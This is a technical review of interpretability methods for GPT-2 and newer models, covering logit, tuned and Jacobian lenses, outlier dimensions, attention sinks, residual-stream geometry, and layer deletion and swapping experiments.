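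We could also keep the current token fixed, for example by looking only at positions where it is "the". A map that supplies only the typical successors of "the" would give almost the same prediction at each of these positions. If the layer-20 translator's predictions instead vary with GPT-2's final ones, the translator must be using context that the first 20 layers have gathered. If a rotation also does nearly as well as a general matrix here, re-encoding becomes the more plausible explanation. Nobody seems to have published either test for GPT-2.

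A prediction that used context could still be incomplete. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe an objection by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead when a problem has an unspoken intermediate step. For example, a model asked how many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood might first represent "heart". If "heart" in the middle layers usually leads to "four" at the end, the training objective rewards a translator for showing "four" immediately. Gurnee and colleagues instead average the derivatives of the last states with respect to the earlier one, which measures how a small change to the earlier state affects the output.

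## The Jacobian lens and its test on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens is a translator that is not trained to match the model's predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They argue that the logit lens fails in earlier layers because the coordinates change from layer to layer, and that their lens corrects for this. On GPT-2, however, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. This could mean that GPT-2's layers share their coordinates, but there are other explanations.

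### An average derivative instead of a fit

Suppose we change one coordinate of a hidden state very slightly and let the model run its remaining layers. The last hidden state changes a little too, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian matrix records these changes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the last state per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

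$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read a state, they multiply it by $J_l$ and then apply the final LayerNorm and output matrix as usual:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LN}_f[J_l h_l]\,W_U$$

Fitting the matrix takes one backward pass per coordinate for each text, which would be 768 passes in GPT-2 small.

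The last state at position $t$ is again the earlier one plus $U_t$, the sum of the later updates. Up to a constant factor, which the final LayerNorm removes, this gives

$$J_l \;\propto\; I + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial U_t}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'>t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The term $I$ leaves the state unchanged, the middle term adds what the later layers do with that state at its own position, and the last term adds its effects on later positions. The logit lens keeps only $I$, so it is the special case of the Jacobian lens where $J_l = I$.

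A derivative can give a very different map from a regression. Suppose a coordinate is 1 after "Barack" and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron writes "Obama" whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5. Across many texts, "Obama" is written whenever the coordinate is 1, so a regression learns to map 1 to "Obama". But a tiny change to a 0 or a 1 never crosses the threshold, so the derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens doesn't show "Obama".

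Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, gives a similar explanation for the lens's advantage over regression in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He says the change is too small to set off further processing. This is only partly true in general, because if the neuron wrote "Obama" in proportion to the coordinate, the derivative would include that too. The Jacobian lens leaves out some of the later layers' computation, but it doesn't isolate a change of coordinates.

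### What the lens finds in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They looked for concepts that the model uses but does not output. In one example, the answer is "red", and reaching it requires the intermediate concept "Mars". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments below about 58% of the depth. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and never ranks "Mars" first.

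*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, shows the same contrast in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. After "the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken concept in advance. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typos.

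Another experiment tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens assigns to a concept. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction, measured by KL divergence. In all three models, swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often along the Jacobian lens's directions than along those of the other two lenses.

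The Jacobian lens, however, was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its KL divergence from the final distribution was higher than even the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, because they designed the lens to show the information the model is using, which often differs from what it will output next.

Their comparison also helps explain the tuned lens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its learned matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the learned constant alone. If GPT-2's translators behave the same way, their better scores in the earliest layers are no evidence of a change of coordinates. (Weight decay during the tuned lens's training may be part of the reason.)

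### Does the advantage come from correcting coordinates?

The strongest evidence that coordinates change between Claude's layers comes from the middle layers, where the Jacobian lens reveals concepts that the logit lens doesn't. But the Jacobian lens also differs from the logit lens by including effects on later tokens, not just the next one.

Nanda illustrates this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", a model may already retrieve "basketball", although that word is very unlikely to come next. A lens that includes later tokens can find it more easily, even if every layer uses the same coordinates. According to Nanda, versions of the Jacobian lens that consider only the current position did only mildly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, so most of the advantage comes from including later tokens. He adds that Gurnee and colleagues still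 found the single-position version visibly better than the logit lens in some earlier layers, an improvement their scores may not capture well.

In the first third of the network, neither lens gives meaningful readings. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something that can't be read with an average derivative.

Results from other models are mixed. Nanda and two students fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts and reproduced the results on translation and typos but not on poetry and arithmetic. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a 2026 study of Minerva-7B, compared how often each lens detected something the model had suppressed. The lenses gave different results on four prompts in the main comparison, and the Jacobian lens was right on all four. With so few cases, this could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

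### The replication on GPT-2

A LessWrong post from 2026 reports the most detailed test on GPT-2. Its author, a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, reimplemented the Jacobian lens to run on an ordinary Mac. Two checks suggest the implementation was correct. With $J_l$ set to the identity, its output was identical to the logit lens's. The derivatives also matched the effects of small changes to the actual network, with a relative error below one in a million.

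The author fitted the lens on 30 sequences and tested it on 60 other prompts. The main measure was the median rank of the model's own top next token, counting from 0. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers before the last. Its median ranks were in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two of those 11, while the logit lens's median ranks stayed between 1 and 43.

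The Jacobian lens isn't meant for next-token prediction, so the author also scored both lenses on the next five tokens of the text, using the states at layer 9. The Jacobian lens again did worse, by about 8 to 9 nats at each position. A difference of 8 nats means it gave the correct token about 1/3,000 of the probability that the other lens did.

With losses this large, the lens probably did worse than spreading the probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The complete small model has a next-token loss of about 3 nats, and a logit lens at layer 9 should have a higher one. Adding 8 nats to that puts the Jacobian lens at 11 or more. It must often have assigned high probability to the wrong tokens, which suggests some distortion and not just missing information.

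In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens lost to the logit lens at 22 of 23 layers. The author counts the remaining layer, layer 0, as a negligible win, but the reported ranks are 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would make it a narrow loss. On the next five tokens, the Jacobian lens trailed by 5.0 nats at the first and 7.3 at the fifth. These gaps are smaller than the 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small, although the author sees the gap widening with model size. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the gap grew for tokens further ahead.

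### Attempts to rescue the lens

The author tried several changes on GPT-2 small, and none gave the Jacobian lens a real win.

The Jacobian lens still trailed at all 11 layers when fitted on 150 sequences instead of 30. Its median rank was 11,184 at the first layer and still 405 at the ninth.

Skipping the first positions of each sequence helped far more. The average of the early layers' median ranks fell from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The logit lens still did better at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from skipping early positions in Sonnet 4.5, so these positions may be a much bigger problem in GPT-2.

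A likely reason is that a few extreme derivatives can dominate an average. If a derivative is 1,000 at the first position and 1 at the other 127, its average is about 8.8, which is far from its value at any position. Nanda skipped the first four tokens in Qwen because their states were unusually long. GPT-2 also has unusual states at the start of a text, along with outlier dimensions that could distort the average in this way.

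Setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ to zero made the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but the lens then produced nearly the same list of common tokens for every prompt, which is enough for decent ranks. Across all 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top tokens, and its top five were generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries mostly involved two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions.

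### How much of an early rank comes from a constant

The same concern applies to the logit lens, because of the constant list of scores that comes from the final LayerNorm's bias. The author removed this list from both lenses and measured the median ranks again. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small they were:

| Lens | With the constant list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

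The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the constant doesn't explain the gap. But most of the logit lens's apparent early prediction depends on the constant list, whose scores are the same for every text. At the earliest layer tested, the logit lens gives GPT-2's eventual choice a median rank of 43, in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary. Without the list, typically about 900 other tokens score higher.

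A rank of 910 is still much better than chance, so the state seems to contribute something. It may contribute more than that rank suggests, because GPT-2 small's scores for common words came to depend on the bias during training. Without the bias, those words score too low even when the state correctly raises their scores. But the average state might itself raise the scores of common words, and removing the bias would not remove that effect. The control with states from unrelated texts would separate these effects.

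The check matters less for nostalgebraist's plots of GPT-2 XL, which leave the bias out. A commenter on Gurnee and colleagues' work found a similar difference between model sizes with the Jacobian lens. Subtracting the constant moved the lens's top readings towards rarer words in GPT-2 small, but not in GPT-2 large.

### A second test, and a partial repair

Another LessWrong author independently fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 medium, mainly to find out how much compute it takes to run. This version skipped the first 16 positions of each text, but it too agreed less with the model's next-token predictions than the logit lens did. The author traced the problem to a few directions that gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. $J_l$ amplified these directions about ten times as strongly as the direct path through the residual stream did.

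The repair was to add a multiple of the identity:

$$J_l + \lambda I$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the unchanged state, and agreement improved at every layer as $\lambda$ increased. That alone proves little, because the lens becomes the logit lens when $\lambda$ is very large. At layer 12, however, the mixture scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens. If the difference is real, $J_l$ contains something useful that the identity lacks, and the raw lens scores lower because it weights its parts badly. But the evidence is thin, because the difference is small and some samples contained only 32 examples.

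The same experiments help judge whether the first author used too little text. The error in $J_l$ shrank with the square root of the number of texts and was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many texts for the same precision. Too little text could explain some of the poor readings at early layers. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because going from 30 to 150 sequences barely helped, and in Sonnet 4.5 the Jacobian lens beat the other lenses at finding unspoken concepts with as few as 10 texts.

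Another possible cause is that the Jacobian lens has no constant term. A derivative describes how the last state responds to a change in an earlier state, but the lens multiplies it by the whole earlier state. Suppose the later layers turn a coordinate $x$ into $2(x - 5)$. If $x$ is 5.1, the true result is 0.2. The derivative is 2, so the lens gives 10.2, an error of 10 that is the same in every text. GPT-2 has some coordinates with large values in almost every text, so this kind of error could be much larger than the useful part of a reading. Neither author seems to have tested this.

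### Why the identity's win doesn't show shared coordinates

If a model used the same coordinates in every layer, as one reader of the paper suggested some may, the Jacobian lens would have nothing to correct. $J_l$ would then be close to a multiple of the identity, apart from whatever the later layers compute, and the two lenses should perform about equally. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse by thousands of ranks, so $J_l$ must be very different from the identity there, whether because of re-encoding, further computation or a distorted average.

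The Jacobian lens also does worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction in Claude, where Gurnee and colleagues have other evidence that the coordinates change between layers. A worse result on this measure therefore doesn't show whether a model's layers share coordinates. The Jacobian lens's worse results on later tokens in GPT-2 are stronger evidence against it, because predicting later tokens is closer to its purpose, but they still count against only one way of choosing the matrix.

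If GPT-2's layers shared coordinates, no suitable change of coordinates would improve on the identity. The Jacobian lens is only one such change, so its failure to improve on the identity doesn't rule out that others could. Yom Din and colleagues' regression maps do beat the identity through most of GPT-2 XL, though part of their advantage may come from predicting later computation.

The replication is evidence against using the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 without changes, and against assuming that the lens's corrections work in every model. It doesn't test the lens's main purpose, which is to find concepts that a model uses but doesn't output. GPT-2 small may have few such concepts, so a fair test would need simple questions that the model can answer only through an intermediate step.

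For the question of coordinates, a better test would use derivatives at the same position only, skip the first tokens and add a constant that maps the average earlier state to the average last state:

$$\bar h_L + J_l\,(h_l - \bar h_l)$$

The fair comparison would be the same formula with $J_l$ replaced by the identity. If the derivative still did worse, the missing constant, the later tokens and the unusual first positions could not explain why. If it did better, the improvement would have to come from how the later layers transform differences between states, which could include computation as well as re-encoding.

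## Lengths, directions and outlier dimensions across layers

The lenses and translators test hidden states by decoding them into words. We can also compare the vectors' lengths and directions across layers, which doesn't depend on the output matrix. These comparisons are limited as a test of whether the layers share a space, because a handful of coordinates dominates most of them and some of the measurements can't detect a change of coordinates at all.

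### Growing states and fading contributions

GPT-2's hidden states get longer with depth. Heimersheim and Turner ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and found that the length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, at every position except the first (*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, 2023). This compounds to a factor of about 4.9 over those 36 layers. In GPT-2 small, the growth rate rises with depth.

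Suppose the state has length 100 at layer 5 and includes a component of length 20 that raises the score for "moon". If no later layer changes this component, it still has length 20 at layer 41, but the state now has length 488. The component's length has fallen from 20% of the state's length to about 4%.

This matters because of LayerNorm. Every attention and MLP part works with a copy of the state divided by its spread, so layer 42 receives the component at about a fifth of the strength that layer 6 did. Without that division, a later layer would read the component through a dot product that is the same at both depths. The logit lens divides in the same way. If the component puts "moon" 5 logits ahead of "mat" in the reading at layer 5, it contributes a lead of only about 1 at layer 41. A lead of 5 makes "moon" about 148 times as likely as "mat", while a lead of 1 makes it less than three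 times as likely. An early reading can therefore disappear even though no layer has erased or re-encoded the component.

Heimersheim and Turner suspect that the growth serves to produce this fading, though they call it a guess. To erase a component exactly, a layer would have to write its negative, but the layer's input is normalized and so doesn't show the component's true size. Writing new information slightly larger than the old is easier. They do have evidence that the growth is built into the weights. The attention weights grow at about the same rate as attention's outputs, and the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produce larger and larger outputs even for random inputs of equal size.

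GPT-2 doesn't need a separately computed divisor at each position. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation that each LayerNorm divides by with a fixed average, then briefly trained the models further. The loss on a filtered text collection rose by between 0.03 (XL) and 0.10 (medium). Each LayerNorm had its own average, so the divisor no longer varied between positions but was still larger in later layers.

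The division complicates measuring a component's contribution, because removing the component's output also changes the divisor, which rescales everything else in the state. In the same study, estimates of an attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small were off by 49% of the average effect when they treated the divisor as fixed.

To lengthen the state by 4.5%, an update needs 4.5% of the state's length if it points exactly along the state, but $\sqrt{1.045^2-1}$, or about 30%, if it is at a right angle. Heimersheim and Turner found that the actual updates are too short to produce this growth at right angles, so they must point partly along the existing state.

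### Three coordinates out of 768

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and it would average close to 0 for random directions in 768 dimensions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured it between the states of randomly chosen words in different sentences in the 12-layer GPT-2. The average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer, as if all the states lay in a narrow cone.

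A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

so we can see which coordinates produce it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2 small, three coordinates account for most of the average:

| Layer | Average cosine | Share from the three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
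| 1 | 0.63 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 74% |
| 9 | 0.47 | 71% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% |

The average never exceeded 0.25 in GPT-2's layers once the five largest coordinates were removed. The cone comes mostly from a few outlier dimensions whose values are far from zero in nearly every text.

Part of the jump at layer 12 may come from the final LayerNorm rather than the last layer. Both studies took their states from the Hugging Face library, which returns GPT-2's last state after this LayerNorm, including its gains and biases. The other rows describe states before it is applied.

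One very large coordinate can hide differences in the others when two states are compared by cosine. For example, the states (3, 0) and (0, 3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If both also have a third coordinate of 30, they become (3, 0, 30) and (0, 3, 30), and their cosine is 900/909, or about 0.99. These two vectors could belong to unrelated words at one layer, or they could be the same word's state before and after a quarter turn of the first two coordinates. In the second case, the cosine of 0.99 would hide a complete change of encoding.

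The outlier dimensions also affect which pairs look more alike than others. At layer 11, cosines computed without the top three coordinates explain only 35% of the variation in the original cosines. The effect on distances can be larger. At layer 9, distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explain 0.2% of the variation in the original distances.

Coordinates that dominate a similarity measure need not dominate the predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed individual coordinates in GPT-2's last layer and found that zeroing those responsible for the high cosine similarities barely changed the output. However, *Basic facts about language model internals*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that zeroing outlier dimensions has a large effect on the loss. The two results may be compatible. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate by setting its LayerNorm gain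 and bias to zero, so its original value still contributed to LayerNorm's divisor. Zeroing it in the residual stream also shrinks the divisor, which enlarges every other coordinate.

### The first position

In GPT-2, the most extreme values occur only at the first position of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, a study of many models that included all four sizes of GPT-2. In most of the models, these values appear within the first few layers, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink at the end.

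*The curious case of the BOS token* (Dial, 2025) reports that coordinate 447 in GPT-2 small reaches about 3,000 at the first position, while values at later positions are typically a hundred times smaller. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found two more such coordinates, 138 and 378, and traced all three to the position vector that GPT-2 adds to the first token. The first MLP turns this vector into a few very large values, which later attention heads use to find the first position. Averaged over most of the layers, that position receives 56% of the attention from the second half of a 40-token text.

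The word at the first position hardly affects the attention share. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the first token's embedding to zero but kept its position vector, the share stayed at 56%. When they gave the first position the second position's position vector, the share fell to 2%. Consistent with this, Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11, two states from the first position have an average cosine above 0.99 whatever the words are, compared with 0.62 for other positions.

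Sun and colleagues explain that when LayerNorm is applied to such a state, the huge values determine almost the whole divisor, so the other coordinates shrink towards zero and the normalized state looks nearly the same in every text. In Llama 2, a newer open model, setting the huge values to zero ruined the predictions, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. In that model, at least, the huge values work as constants and carry little information about the text.

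The first position can distort an average over a whole text. If 127 states have length 1 and the first has length 100, the first contributes 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,127, or nearly 99%. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a long enough first state must create one dominant direction, and observes the effect in Pythia, LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma and Bloom. In those models, the middle layers where the first state becomes very long also look strongly compressed, as if they stored little. The study didn't test GPT-2, but the argument applies to any model with such a state.

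The outlier dimensions are weak evidence that GPT-2's layers share coordinates. Conjecture found that GPT-2 small's outliers stay in the same coordinates from block to block. Since the residual stream has no privileged basis, something in the model or its training must single out these coordinates, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah point out. If GPT-2 rotated its whole state arbitrarily at each layer, the outliers would move too. But three near-constant coordinates can stay fixed because no layer needs to change them, while the other 765 change their meaning.

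### What each similarity measure ignores

We can't tell from cosines within a layer whether layers share coordinates, because rotating every state in a layer the same way leaves those cosines unchanged. So nostalgebraist's imaginary network, with a different rotation at each layer, would have the same average cosines as GPT-2. We have to compare states from different layers, and there are three common ways to do that.

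The simplest measure is the cosine between one token's states at two layers. It is unaffected by length and changes under rotation, but it also falls when layers only add new information. If the updates between layers 5 and 41 were all at right angles to the layer-5 state, the 4.9-fold growth in length would imply a cosine of 1/4.9, or about 0.2, even though the sum would still contain the layer-5 state unchanged.

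Belrose and colleagues measured drift in Pythia with covariance similarity, which doesn't depend on a layer's average state or on which text produced which state. It also stays the same if every coordinate in a layer changes sign, because the product of any two coordinates doesn't change. That sign change would reverse the sign of every score from a logit lens without biases.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, asks whether the texts that have similar states at one layer also have similar states at the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the states of the same tokens at two layers, one row per token, with each column's average subtracted. The linear version is

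$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If we rotate every state in the second layer, $Y$ becomes $YR$. Multiplying by a rotation doesn't change a sum of squares, so the numerator and the denominator both stay the same. CKA therefore gives GPT-2 and the rotating network identical scores at every pair of layers, although the logit lens would read one and get nonsense from the other.

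| Measure | What it ignores | Does it detect a rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between a token's two states | Length | Yes |
| Covariance similarity | Average state, overall size, a reversal of all signs, which text is which | Usually |
| CKA | Average state, overall size, every rotation | No |

High CKA between two layers is thus no evidence that the output matrix can read them directly. But if CKA were high where the lens failed and a fitted rotation succeeded, a change of coordinates would be the natural explanation. All three measures give most weight to coordinates with large values or large variances, so the outlier dimensions can determine the result.

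### Three phases in Qwen and OLMo

Two studies from 2026 describe how the geometry changes with depth in newer models. Neither tested GPT-2.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they found the directions in the hidden state that the lens's learned matrix changes most, and measured how far these directions overlap with the next layer's. The overlap rises, stays roughly level and then falls, which they divide into three phases:

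| Phase | Average share of depth | Top-1 agreement of the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding and multiplexing | 20% | about 1% |
| Hoisting and overriding | 59% | 3% to 10% |
| Focal convergence | 21% | 30% to 50% |

In their interpretation, the first phase writes several candidate tokens into overlapping directions, the second raises one above the others, and the third rewrites that token in a form the output matrix can read. Deeper models mainly have a longer second phase. The tuned lens recovers the final token at 20% to 35% of positions in the first phase and at about 56% in the second, well before the logit lens can.

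If the interpretation is right, these models hold much of their prediction, until the last fifth of the network, in a form that only a translator can read. But the directions come from the translator, not the model, and a translator can supply likely next words that no layer has written yet. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their method also looks for one boundary in each half of the network, so it always reports three phases, even if the change is gradual. The logit lens's late improvement doesn't depend on this method and is the firmer result.

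They also found that each layer's update is nearly at a right angle to the state. This can be consistent with GPT-2 XL, where updates point partly along the state, because a small overlap is enough to lengthen the state. For example, an update with 20% of the state's length lengthens the state by 4.5% when the cosine between them is only 0.13.

### Rotation and small changes

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) studies how each layer transforms small changes to its input. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the derivative of every layer's output with respect to its input in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. This gives a separate matrix for each layer, whereas the Jacobian lens averages the effects of all the remaining layers.

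In each layer, about 98% of this matrix's eigenvalues come in complex pairs, and each pair describes a rotation in a plane combined with stretching or shrinking. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that information passes through rotations at every depth. The percentage is weak evidence for that, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the rotations are.

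Their measure of alignment is more informative. It compares the 64 input directions a layer responds to most strongly with the 64 output directions of those responses. The score is 1 if the two sets coincide and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, so early layers change the directions of their strongest signals, while late layers mostly preserve them. The alignment in late layers comes mainly from the skip connection, without which the score stays below about 0.20 at every depth.

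OLMo's saved training checkpoints show that training creates much of this pattern. Before training, the middle layers average 0.95 and the late layers 0.98. After training, they average 0.65 and 0.86. Training therefore moved OLMo's layers away from the default described in the skip-connection argument, where the representation stays in place, and it moved the middle layers more than the late ones. GPT-2 might behave similarly, which would fit the output matrix's success in its last layers, but confirming this would require the same measurement on GPT-2.

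Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the matrices of all of Llama's layers together. The product's effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of the effect, was only 6.7 out of 4,096. They take this to mean that only about seven directions of change survive to the end. But a few extreme directions can dominate effective rank, as they can cosine similarity. If a matrix stretches one direction by 100 and leaves 999 others at their original size, its effective rank is about 2.5, although no direction has been lost. A similar imbalance affected the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 medium.

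### GPT-2 without its outliers

GPT-2's layers look much more alike once we correct for the outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each coordinate's average and divided by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate counts equally. They checked how well cosines between words matched human judgments of similarity in four collections of word pairs. The match gets much worse towards the last layers in the uncorrected states, but after the correction the later layers do about as well as the middle ones.

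Removing five coordinates also makes occurrences of the same word clearly more similar than random words at every layer. Every layer therefore retains substantial information about the current word, even though it is no longer the logit lens's top-ranked word after one block. With all coordinates included, Ethayarajh found that occurrences of the same word are hardly more similar than random words in the last layer, which suggests that context has replaced nearly everything about the word.

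These results support the view that GPT-2 keeps information about words at all depths, and they remove one reason to think that its last layers use a radically different representation. Both tests compare states within a single layer, so they don't show that the information stays in the same coordinates from one layer to the next.

A direct test would put every coordinate on the same scale at two layers, leave out the first position, and compare each token's states at the two depths. We could do this once with the coordinates as they are and once after fitting the best rotation on other texts. If the rotation barely improved the match, the layers would share most of their coordinates, at least for the information they have in common. That information might be mostly the current word, so we should repeat the comparison among occurrences of a single word, where only the context differs.

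## Deleting, swapping and tracing layers

Whether GPT-2's layers are interchangeable depends on what its later layers can do with a state from another depth. If they can use it, the encodings are compatible for GPT-2 itself. Lenses and translators can't show this, so researchers test it by rearranging a trained model's layers and measuring how much its predictions change.

The simplest rearrangement is to delete a layer, so that the next one receives the state from one step earlier. Another is to swap two neighbours. If layer A normally runs before layer B, the state after both is

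$$h + A(h) + B\big(h + A(h)\big)$$

and after a swap it is

$$h + B(h) + A\big(h + B(h)\big)$$

After a swap, both layers still contribute, but each computes its update from a state one layer away from its usual input. nostalgebraist's imaginary network, with an arbitrary rotation at every layer, would fail both the deletion and swapping tests, because layer B could use only states that layer A had just rotated.

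### What GPT-2 tolerates

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers at every depth in all four sizes of GPT-2 and in four Pythia models, without retraining. They checked how often the altered model's top token matched the original's on a million tokens from the Pile. Across the models, deletions and swaps retained 72% to 95% of the original top-1 accuracy. That range can't include the first layer, because either change there ruined the predictions and left the models highly uncertain about every token.

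Lad and colleagues show the separate GPT-2 results only as curves, but describe GPT-2 as more robust than Pythia. They suggest two reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. GPT-2's layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less of the model.

Pythia and GPT-2 differ most at the last two layers. Swapping them is catastrophic in Pythia but leaves GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged. GPT-2 still needs its last layer, which changes the top token at a third of positions in the 24-layer model, by Geva and colleagues' counts. So what GPT-2's last layer adds seems to matter much more than whether it runs last or second to last.

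The damage from deleting the first layer is harder to interpret. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. In GPT-2 it also moves the state away from the current word and creates the huge values that later attention heads use to locate the first position. Deleting the layer removes all of these functions at once, so the damage can't be attributed specifically to a change of encoding.

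*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports exactly how much removing layers harms the 24-layer GPT-2's performance on WikiText-2. Layers are numbered from 0, and the last column shows the increase expected from removing several layers if their individual increases compounded.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Increase | Expected from single removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | – | – |
| 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% | – |
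| 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% | – |
| 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% | – |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 22.3% | 18.0% |

Removing some combinations of layers does far more damage. A pruning method that scored each layer separately ranked layers 2 and 3 as the least important. Removing layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3%, but removing both raised it by 63.2%. Perhaps layer 4 can use a state from one layer earlier than usual but not from two, or perhaps layers 2 and 3 can each partly replace the other.

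### Shared encoding or small updates?

A model can still work after a deletion simply because the deleted layer did very little to the representation. In the example of a quarter turn spread over 48 layers, each layer rotates the representation by just under 2 degrees. Deleting one layer leaves all later states about 2 degrees off, which should hardly matter, while skipping 30 layers leaves them about 56 degrees off. Single deletions therefore rule out large rotations between neighbouring layers, but not a slow drift.

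Swapping layers is more informative than deleting them. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers does less harm than deleting one. The swapped layers must still contribute something useful at the wrong depth, so they aren't simply dispensable. This is good evidence that neighbouring middle layers are interchangeable.

It says little about longer distances, because small updates nearly commute anyway. To first order, the two orders of running A and B differ by

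$$B'(h)\,A(h) - A'(h)\,B(h)$$

where $A'$ and $B'$ are derivatives that describe how each layer's update responds to a change in its input. Suppose every update has 10% of the state's length, and a layer passes on changes in its input at up to 10% of their strength. Deleting a layer then causes an immediate error of 10%, and swapping two causes at most about 2%. The same holds in a network whose encoding rotates slowly.

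Garcia tested longer distances by copying one layer's weights into another's place, for all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2. Each pair's score is the KL divergence from the original predictions in the worse of the two directions. The score was below 0.10 nats for 98 pairs and below 0.05 for 18. Most pairs within layers 3 to 12 scored below 0.10, which looks like strong support for interchangeability across nearly ten layers.

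However, the copied layer has to do better than an empty slot. Deleting layer 5 raises the loss by about 0.05 nats, the logarithm of 1.051. If GPT-2's probabilities are roughly accurate, the KL divergence after that deletion should be about the same size. By this rough comparison, many of the 98 copies do no better than a missing layer, and some do worse. (Garcia's figures also need some caution. Every pair that includes the last layer supposedly exceeds 2 nats, yet the last two layers count as a pair below 0.10.)

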